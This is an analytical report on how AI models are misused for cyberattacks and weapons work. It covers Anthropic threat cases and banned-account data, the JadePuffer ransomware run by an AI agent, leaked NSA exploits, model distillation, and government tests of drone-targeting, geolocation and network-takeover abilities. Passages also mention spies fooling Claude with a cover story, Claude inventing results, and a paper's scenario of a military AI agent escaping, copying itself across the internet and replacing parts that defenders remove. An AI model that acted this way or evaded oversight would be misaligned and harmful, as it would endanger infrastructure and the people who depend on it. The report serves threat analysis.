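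In the cases Anthropic published, GTG-1002's method has spread to every class of attacker. A Russian-speaking spy had AI agents that rebuilt his hacking tools whenever security software detected them. Two Chinese undergraduates belonged to a team whose agents searched for unknown software flaws while the team was away. A lone political activist took about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show that state spies, profit-seeking criminals and activists can all use the method, but not how many do.

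### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

A larger set of records gives a better idea of typical misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber-related misuse over one year. They summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques used and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. This gave 13,873 observations. Most accounts used Claude for several purposes, so the shares below overlap.

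| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered, which GTG-1002 and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did routinely. Attacks carried out almost entirely by agents therefore seem to be a small part of the misuse Anthropic catches. That may already be changing, because the data end in March 2026 and the later report covers cases up to August.

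Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up ratings of how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. A person who writes working malicious software therefore scores fairly high even if nobody uses it. The score measures how much attention a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

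Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic's investigators got better at finding serious offenders, the share would rise even if the offenders stayed the same. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may favour more active ones. Guru and colleagues also say that the total number of attackers is growing, which this sample can't show.

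The techniques changed less than the scores. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Requests for finding user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and requests for automated data theft 6.2% more common, while requests for developing attack tools fell by 12%. This modest shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out is consistent with the case reports.

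There is some evidence for the fear that AI will turn amateurs into dangerous attackers. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the second half of the year, more people of low and middling skill used Claude in live attacks. These results support the view that skill matters less than it did, but the evidence isn't ideal because Anthropic judged both skill and risk from the same records.

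The number of techniques used is also a poor measure of risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike them, it used software that let Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for a person.

### JadePuffer, a case from outside Anthropic

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data so that an attacker can demand money to unlock it. In July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported what it believes to be the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from beginning to end. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications. The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, then attacked a second server that held a company's databases. It encrypted 1,342 configuration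 records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

Sysdig could not see the attacker's conversations with an AI model, so Clark had to infer that a model was involved. The commands contained notes explaining the purpose of each step. People rarely write such notes in code they will use once, but language models do so by default. After a failed login, the attacker found the cause and sent a working 15-line correction within 31 seconds. The attacker also responded to a planted text in a way that made sense only if something had understood it. (The planted text suggests that the entry server was a decoy for studying attackers.) Together, these details are convincing evidence that a language model was running the attack, though they reveal little about its instructions.

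Silicon Canals, citing TechCrunch, reports that a person still chose the target, set up the attack servers and supplied the agent's credentials. Clark says only that the origin of the database password is unknown. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thought the operator looked like an amateur.

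The agent created an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note matches an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. In that case, any payment would have gone to a stranger. But the address belongs to a working wallet, and Clark could not rule out that the operator controlled it.

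The operator improved quickly. On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the attacker had returned to the same server with the same contact address and purpose-built ransomware. The new program targeted the files of trained AI models, which can be expensive to replace. It also stored its keys so that the attacker could unlock the files later, which corrected the worst mistake from the start of the month, when the operator had looked like an amateur.

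JadePuffer matters as evidence because Sysdig observed it from a server under attack, whereas Anthropic observed its own model. Both companies found agents doing the technical work for a human who had set them going. But Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) points out that the JadePuffer account comes from a single vendor, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks. According to breached.company, Sysdig couldn't determine which model the attacker used or who supplied it, so the model could have been a commercial service or an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers.

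Attacks of this kind seem to have been still fairly rare in mid-2026, judging by the criminal market. The security company ZeroFox saw trade in malicious chatbots and stolen AI credentials grow rapidly in the first half of the year, but found no one selling ready-made kits for attacks by AI agents. It judged the agents' work unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that fail, as JadePuffer's first one would have. Anthropic, however, points to free software that automates much of an attack. Both can be right, because a capable person can build such a system from free parts even if a less capable person can't yet buy one.

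Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, also thought full autonomy was still to come. It warned on 7 July that attackers would soon be able to run fully autonomous attacks through every stage of a break-in, according to the British cybersecurity site Assured (2026). Sysdig had claimed six days earlier that this had already happened. They may disagree partly about whether an attack counts as autonomous when a person has picked the victim.

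### How far to trust company threat reports

AI suppliers can see activity that other investigators cannot. Governments, United Nations panels and outside researchers have uncovered weapons programmes by studying recovered hardware and public sources, but those methods work best after someone has built or fired a weapon. Anthropic could see the Yemeni cell developing its software and returning after the failed launch. It could also see requests that its safeguards blocked, which leave no trace outside its systems.

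But a supplier sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its account of GTG-1002. It also says the case probably reflects how attackers use other companies' models, but it gives no data from those companies. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences was also running a model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see the work. Criminals who use only open-weight models, or who avoid detection, will not appear in Anthropic's records.

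We can learn little from the published cases about how common misuse is, because they leave out offenders whom nobody caught and Anthropic selected them from those it did catch. Counts from a defined set of activity are more useful. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Next Web reports that most of the influence campaigns Anthropic caught drew little or no genuine engagement before it stopped them.

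Anthropic often can't be sure who is misusing its models. These users hide their location behind rented servers and other people's accounts, so the company has to judge who they are from their language, working habits and choice of targets. It usually acknowledges this uncertainty, calling the ShinyHunters affiliates "suspected" and the Russian drone builders "likely" freelancers, but headlines tend to omit these qualifiers.

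Intent can be even harder to establish, especially in biology, where the same experiment may help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic described five biological cases, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them meant harm. One was a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would alter a mosquito-borne virus. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic and co-wrote the study of banned accounts, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon. None of the five cases is an example of terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, which many people fear.

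Anthropic also has an interest in how people understand these events. Reporting dangerous uses of Claude and the bans that followed makes the model look powerful and the company look vigilant. Its account of GTG-1002 ends by recommending AI for cyber defence, which it sells. The September report accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models. But the company also disclosed that its safeguards let through some of the missile work, that spies had fooled Claude with a cover story, and that Claude had invented results. These admissions deserve more trust because they go against the company's interest.

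Outsiders can check some of these reports better than others. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contains no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. The September 2026 report includes them for several of the cyber cases. It also notes that in July Microsoft had published its own account of a method the Russian-speaking spy used to reach hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. Microsoft's account supports part of that case independently, because Microsoft could observe the attack without Anthropic's logs. The telecommunications company Verizon included some of the results on banned accounts in its yearly report on data breaches, but as Anthropic's partner and using Anthropic's data. For the Yemeni cell, comparable support might come from recovered rocket parts, seized computers or testimony from its members.

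## Military software and weapons that were stolen, captured or copied

Hostile actors have already obtained software built for military and intelligence use, and the attacks that followed did billions of dollars of damage. The best-documented cases involve hacking tools that contained no AI. Armed groups have also obtained drones, but people usually aimed them. Cases involving AI itself are less well documented. A suspected Russian group has stolen software for a drone's vision system, and companies have copied the abilities of commercial models on a huge scale. But Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025.

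### The NSA tools behind WannaCry and NotPetya

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Defense Department, breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. To do this, it writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other people's software. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team that most specialists believe is part of the NSA. The Shadow Brokers gave away samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, describes two ways the tools may have leaked. Someone may have broken into a server from which the NSA launched attacks, or an NSA employee may have left the tools on a remote computer by mistake.

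A final, large release came on 14 April 2017. It included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, and DoublePulsar, a hidden entrance that lets an attacker return to a computer after breaking in. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier. International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the NSA had told Microsoft about the leak but not the public. Many owners had not installed the fix. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools infected more than 400,000 computers within weeks.

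On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, most of which run hospitals, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The health service lost an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five areas had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. The disruption could have been worse, but that evening a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped WannaCry from locking devices.

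American authorities blame North Korea. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* sets out charges against Park Jin Hyok, whom it describes as a member of a government hacking team. Prosecutors also accuse the team of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. No court has tested these allegations, which make it hard to say whether the NSA's exploit had reached a state or a criminal gang.

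NotPetya followed on 27 June. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)* describes how attackers sent it out through an update to MeDoc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. Once inside a company, it spread with the help of EternalBlue. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but NotPetya also crippled the shipping company Maersk and closed ports around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses Russian military intelligence officers of creating and releasing it. If that is right, one country's military turned a rival's tool into a weapon within about ten weeks of the tool's publication. NotPetya also cut off staff at a Pennsylvania hospital network from their surgery, radiology and cardiology computer systems for about a week.

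The White House put the total cost of NotPetya at $10 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cited $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by late 2017, and thought the real cost was probably much higher. Later figures for six of the largest victims add up to about $2.3 billion. None of these figures shows how much of the cost was due to the NSA's exploit. The corrupted tax software would have done serious harm in Ukraine even without it.

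Slow updating also made the damage worse. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running either Windows without the fix or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the fix. The National Audit Office also reports that health officials had inspected computer security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

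Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Fortune (2017) reported that he also criticised governments for stockpiling flaws instead of having them fixed. His comparison understates the problem in one way, because a thief can fire a stolen missile only once. Two hostile governments apparently used EternalBlue within seven weeks of each other, and the NSA still had its own copy.

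Buckeye, an espionage group that researchers generally link to China, was using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec's *Buckeye* traces a version of DoublePulsar to the group's attacks in Hong Kong and Belgium on 31 March 2016, over a year before the tool's publication. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, the group got the tool without stealing it, because the NSA exposed it to copying with each use.

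### From a military contractor to thieves

The American authorities blame governments for both WannaCry and NotPetya. More recently, criminals who seem to have had no state behind them obtained Coruna, a collection of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. During 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, first saw a surveillance company's customer use it against selected targets. Suspected Russian spies then used it against Ukrainians who visited certain websites. Finally, Google found that a criminal group operating from China had it.

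Coruna may have started as a tool for Western governments. Two former employees of L3Harris, an American military contractor, told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division developed at least part of it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Chinese group used it in broad campaigns to steal money and cryptocurrency. If the former employees are right, this case is very close to what the public fears, because a contractor's tool reached spies and then thieves. How it changed hands remains unclear.

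An insider can sell such tools directly. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components over three years. His employer meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly sells to the Russian government. In early 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury watches, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. The former employees' account of Coruna covers who built the kit but not how it got out, so it does not establish a link to this sale.

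### Armed drones

Armed groups can often get drones without stealing them. Islamic State bought hobby quadcopters and used them to drop grenades on Iraqi troops in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Mexican cartels have fixed explosives to commercial drones. The Houthis in Yemen obtained larger, longer-range models with help from Iran. In these well-known cases, a pilot steered the drone using a video feed, or the drone flew to coordinates entered beforehand, so they don't show that armed groups can get AI that chooses targets.

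The Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for a drone swarm wanted to take that further step, but Anthropic reported no attack. We can't tell from one unfinished project whether another group has succeeded. The project still suggests that a small team may be able to write targeting software with a commercial model's help. If so, a group could get such software without capturing a military drone.

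### Stolen and copied AI

Anthropic describes a theft of AI-related military technology by GTG-20006, its name for the Russian-speaking spy whose AI agents rebuilt his hacking tools, and anyone working with him. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, and Anthropic considers the work consistent with Russian state espionage. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which contains the programs and instructions that engineers need to build on the product. Over several days the group worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, and found details of a model that the maker had not yet announced.

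People worry about this kind of theft of AI-related drone software, though the thief in this case apparently worked for a state. Anthropic does not claim that the software reached a criminal gang or that anyone built a working drone from it. The stolen material might help Russia copy the system, find ways to defeat it or pressure the suppliers.

Copying a commercial model through distillation is far more common, if Anthropic's counts are right. In February 2026 the company reported 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories. By September it had caught further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, and one campaign was much larger than those reported in February combined.

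| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the laboratories by intensity. They are also one company's accusations against its competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a copy learned from them. Even so, the methods Anthropic describes suggest a determined effort. The laboratories mainly wanted the reasoning the model produces before it answers, because this is especially useful for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the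 customers, and trained on the answers.

That practice also caused a leak. One DeepSeek user was handling data from a government agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. When DeepSeek forwarded his requests, it sent an American AI company working passwords for a Russian government database. Organisations that use commercial AI can evidently leak secrets without being hacked.

Distillation could help criminals even though the laboratories accused of it are ordinary businesses. Anthropic says its own experiments show that a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from a stronger one, even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Several of the accused laboratories also publish the weights of many of their models, so a criminal could download an imitation without paying to train it, though it is uncertain how good the imitation would be.

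As far as Anthropic can tell, its most restricted models have fared better. It saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use, and the Russian-speaking extortionists tried but failed to access an unreleased version of Claude. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking ability of Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model. It gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and its employees turned to models they considered less well protected.

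The people who copied these models obtained their answers, not their weights. Weights have leaked before, but from a weaker model. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Bengio and colleagues stated that there was no confirmed public theft of frontier models' weights, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the owner may not notice or may keep quiet. Disclosure can also come late, as when Symantec published its finding about Buckeye three years after the group first used the NSA's tools.

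### Could a military AI agent escape or change hands?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the next leaked cyber weapon could be a military AI agent that plans and carries out entire cyberattacks on its own. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but they expect governments to want them. A state can frighten an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government. Rivalry could then push states to field such agents before testing them properly.

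The paper describes two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Someone could leak the agent's weights, or a government could lend it to an allied militia or criminal group. The agent could also escape from a laboratory or a military operation and spread copies of itself across the internet. Dubber and Lazar imagine it dividing its model among many computers and replacing any part that defenders removed. They compare an out-of-control drone to an industrial accident because it eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but an escaped cyber agent would have no such limit.

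Misuse is easier to believe than escape, because hacking software has already passed from one user to another, as the NSA tools and Coruna did. Neither case is a comparable precedent for escape, which also requires the agent to do more.

A military AI agent would first have to be reliable. Dubber and Lazar accept that AI agents are fragile, but they argue that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, since every packet of data carries labels. They point out that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage although each was only a few hundred kilobytes long and neither could adapt. This is a good reason to worry about infrastructure, but weaker evidence that an AI agent would work, because the two programs succeeded largely by repeating the same few methods on huge numbers of similar machines. A military agent would have to choose targets and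 decide when to strike, which Dubber and Lazar call the weakest part of current technology.

An agent would also have to hide a large model. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time. An agent might also put its full model only on powerful idle machines and leave small programs elsewhere. But a theft ends once the data have gone, while a model must keep using electricity and expensive chips. Defenders who miss a large transfer might still notice a machine running at full capacity for months. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that splitting a model between distant computers slows it down, but they expect well-funded states to solve this within a few years.

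Some of the argument has become stronger since 2025. Dubber and Lazar thought the main remaining task was to join existing AI tools into one working system. The operators behind GTG-1002 and JadePuffer have since used AI agents through most stages of a real attack. Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002 because it depended on Claude running on the supplier's computers. An agent that carried its own model could not be cut off this way, so the security of military models' weights matters even to someone who doubts the escape scenario.

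Dubber and Lazar expect little from a ban, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny. They would rather prevent leaks, develop defences against such agents and make sure people can still run power and water systems by hand. Manual controls would also help against ordinary hackers, so the case for them doesn't depend on the paper's more speculative claims.

### Why code spreads, and what a thief still needs

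Nuclear material cannot be duplicated, and producing it takes large plants. If a thief takes a kilogram, inspectors can discover the loss by weighing what remains. Software has none of these protections. A seller can keep a copy of what he sells, and his customer can sell it again. Inspection is also harder, because a government that shows an exploit to an inspector risks losing the surprise that makes it useful.

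Unlike uranium, exploits can become useless after a software update. Coruna works only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it fails against the latest version. But old devices stay in use for years, and attackers can adapt their tools. Someone was still developing Buckeye's exploit program in March 2019, days after Microsoft had fixed the last of the flaws it relied on.

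No such update can disable a stolen AI model, because the thief runs it on his own machines. But the largest AI models need many specialised chips to work at a useful speed, whereas WannaCry could run on an old office computer. A government already has such chips. A gang could rent them under a false name, but that would cost money and leave a trail for investigators.

The thief also needs the software and hardware that the model depends on. Buckeye apparently never obtained FuzzBunch, the program the Equation Group used to manage its tools, and Symantec infers that Buckeye had only a limited selection of those tools. A drone's vision software may depend on a particular camera and processor, and it may fail in places that look different from its training images. Skilled engineers can work around such gaps, and AI may now make that work faster. GTG-20006 needed only days to understand the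 system it had stolen.

Finally, a stolen copy starts to become outdated as soon as the owner improves the original. The thief then has to improve the copy himself or steal again. Alibaba seems to have kept taking from Claude, since Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers in three successive versions of its own model.

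## Controlled tests of how much AI helps an attacker

Case reports rarely show how much a model helped an attacker, because nobody knows how, for example, the Yemeni cell's rocket programme would have gone without Claude. Controlled tests give a better idea because researchers set the task and measure the result. They show that the best models can now do some of an attacker's software work by themselves, including taking over a well-protected simulated company network. The evidence that AI helps with physical work is weaker. In the largest laboratory trial, AI made no clear difference to how many beginners completed the work, though the models dated from mid-2025.

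In a capability test, researchers give a model a task, usually in a simulation, and count how often it succeeds. An uplift trial measures whether people do better with AI than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give AI to only one, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and motivation on average, so a large difference between them probably comes from the AI.

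A model can pass a capability test and still provide little uplift, because its user may already know how to do the task, may find the same help on the internet, or may not understand the answer well enough to act on it. A model that fails at the whole job can still provide a lot of uplift if it gets someone past the step where they were stuck. But when software does all the work, capability and uplift are nearly the same. If an AI agent can break into a network after one instruction, anyone who can use the agent can attempt the break-in, even with no hacking skill.

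### Steering a simulated drone

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a companion to the company's September report on misuse, describes capability tests in which five models wrote software to fly a small drone in a simulator. Each model launched the drone, received the sort of data a human engineer would have after a test flight, and revised its program before trying again. In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle that the testers had marked in the first camera image. Each model had five trials of twelve launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches.

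Four of the models were Anthropic's own. The other, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model from Moonshot.

| Model | Hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | Hits on a vehicle at road speed | Hits over all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The models did much worse when the vehicle was hard to see. Only Opus 5 hit a dull-coloured vehicle, on 8% of its launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

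These percentages don't predict how often a real drone would hit its target. The overall figure depends on how many hard settings the testers included, and a few more settings with parked cars would have raised every model's rate. The rates also count early launches, when a model was still finding its mistakes, so the finished software may have been more accurate than the average suggests. With only five trials per setting, the gap between the two Mythos models could be due to chance, but the gap between 80% and 5% is far too wide for chance to explain.

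Opus 5 did best even though Anthropic restricts the Mythos models more tightly. A company that restricts models mainly based on their hacking skill could therefore miss the one that is best at steering drones. Anthropic says it has since added classifiers to detect requests about weapons development, but admits they will be imperfect because the same engineering has many peaceful uses.

Dropping a weight onto a target was easier for the models than hitting a vehicle. When the target stood still, all five models dropped the weight within five metres of it on at least 83% of flights. Even Kimi K3, the open-weight model, did so on 53% of flights when the target moved at a jogger's pace of about three metres per second. With gusting wind and a weaving target, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and the others almost never did. Kimi K3 was therefore close to the best models on the simple version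 of this task, but far behind them at hitting a vehicle.

In another test, the drone had to reach a destination while the testers interfered with its GPS signal. With a normal signal, every model except Sonnet 5 completed the route, usually stopping within a metre or two of the right place. When the signal dropped out near the end, Opus 5 still got within five metres on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. All the models did poorly when a false signal drew the drone slowly off course, and none succeeded on the hardest route. Armies in the war in Ukraine already use jamming and false GPS signals as a defence, and these defeated most of this software, at least in simulation.

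### Locating people from photos and posts

Someone who wants to attack or spy on a person must first find them. Anthropic tested whether models could work out where people had taken 6,000 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The testers hid the location data and gave the models no search engine or other tools. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, meaning that half of its guesses were closer than that. It placed about 24% of the photos within one kilometre of the correct location. The median error was 181 kilometres for Opus 5, 384 for Sonnet 5 and 385 for Kimi K3.

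For comparison, Anthropic used records from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a street-level scene. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 kilometres, and players in a mid-level division were off by 1,714 kilometres. Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos.

That comparison is loose because the players and the models were given different pictures. The players used Google Street View and could turn and move around, which gave them more information. But a Street View scene may be an unremarkable stretch of road, whereas people often photograph famous places, and Anthropic had removed Flickr photos that nobody could locate. The models' lead might therefore come partly from easier pictures. Anthropic also checked whether the models had memorized photos from their training, and found similar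 results with photos taken after the training data ended.

An error of 37 kilometres may identify a city but not a home, and the same is true of most results from a test with written posts. Anthropic gave models a week of public Twitter messages from each of 1,697 users, collected in 2010, and asked where the users lived. The best models had a median error of about 20 kilometres. For 135 users, at least one of six models guessed within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic considered 23 of those mostly lucky guesses. Another 95 users had revealed where they lived by mentioning a street, a student residence or a place they went to.

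The time saved may matter more than the accuracy. In a test with invented social media accounts, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse 37,000 words, which a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Much of the information that could expose people is already public or for sale, but searching through it takes expensive labour, which has kept people fairly safe. If AI makes that labour cheap, a small gang could do what only an intelligence service could afford before. However, the invented accounts were not very realistic, and Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do against real people.

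### Taking over a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have left a series of weaknesses that it can exploit to take over.

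In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete all 32. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it did so in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI later reported 3 of 10.

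| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| July–August | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| July–August | Best publicly released closed model | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
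| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. The summer results come from a joint test with AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. AISI estimated that earlier open-weight models lagged by four to seven months.

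Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. By the standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck, though the growing number of steps completed makes real progress more likely. An unreliable model can still be good enough for a criminal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, an attacker can afford many failed runs, provided they don't alert anyone.

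The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. It has no defenders, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The goal was to gain administrative control of the machines in a fictional company's research division, and the designers did not deliberately build in a route to it.

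Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cyber range. On 1 December, AISI reported that two had. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Allowing for chance, 12 successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate above roughly 70% on this range. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

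The models had to do research to get in. They formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. It also goes beyond the GTG-1002 campaign, in which the agents mostly used ready-made tools.

But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines had automatic security software, but no security staff watched for intruders. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own equipment, while most real organisations use cloud services. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what someone could do with a stolen or unprotected copy, not with an ordinary account.

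Peter Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A bank with staff watching its network around the clock has a defence that AISI didn't test, while a small firm with old software and nobody on duty at night may be an easier target than Zero Energy.

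An earlier assessment, by the security company Irregular in September, was less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but made no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The same model, however, solved Zero Energy every time it completed a run. The two testers may define "hardened" differently, and the faulty router may have made AISI's network easier than AISI intended. The disagreement is a reason not to generalize from either result to all well-protected networks.

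### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on how much AI helps an attacker comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be useful for making a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

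The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours each weekday over eight weeks. Each worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had also registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not switch to a more favorable one later.

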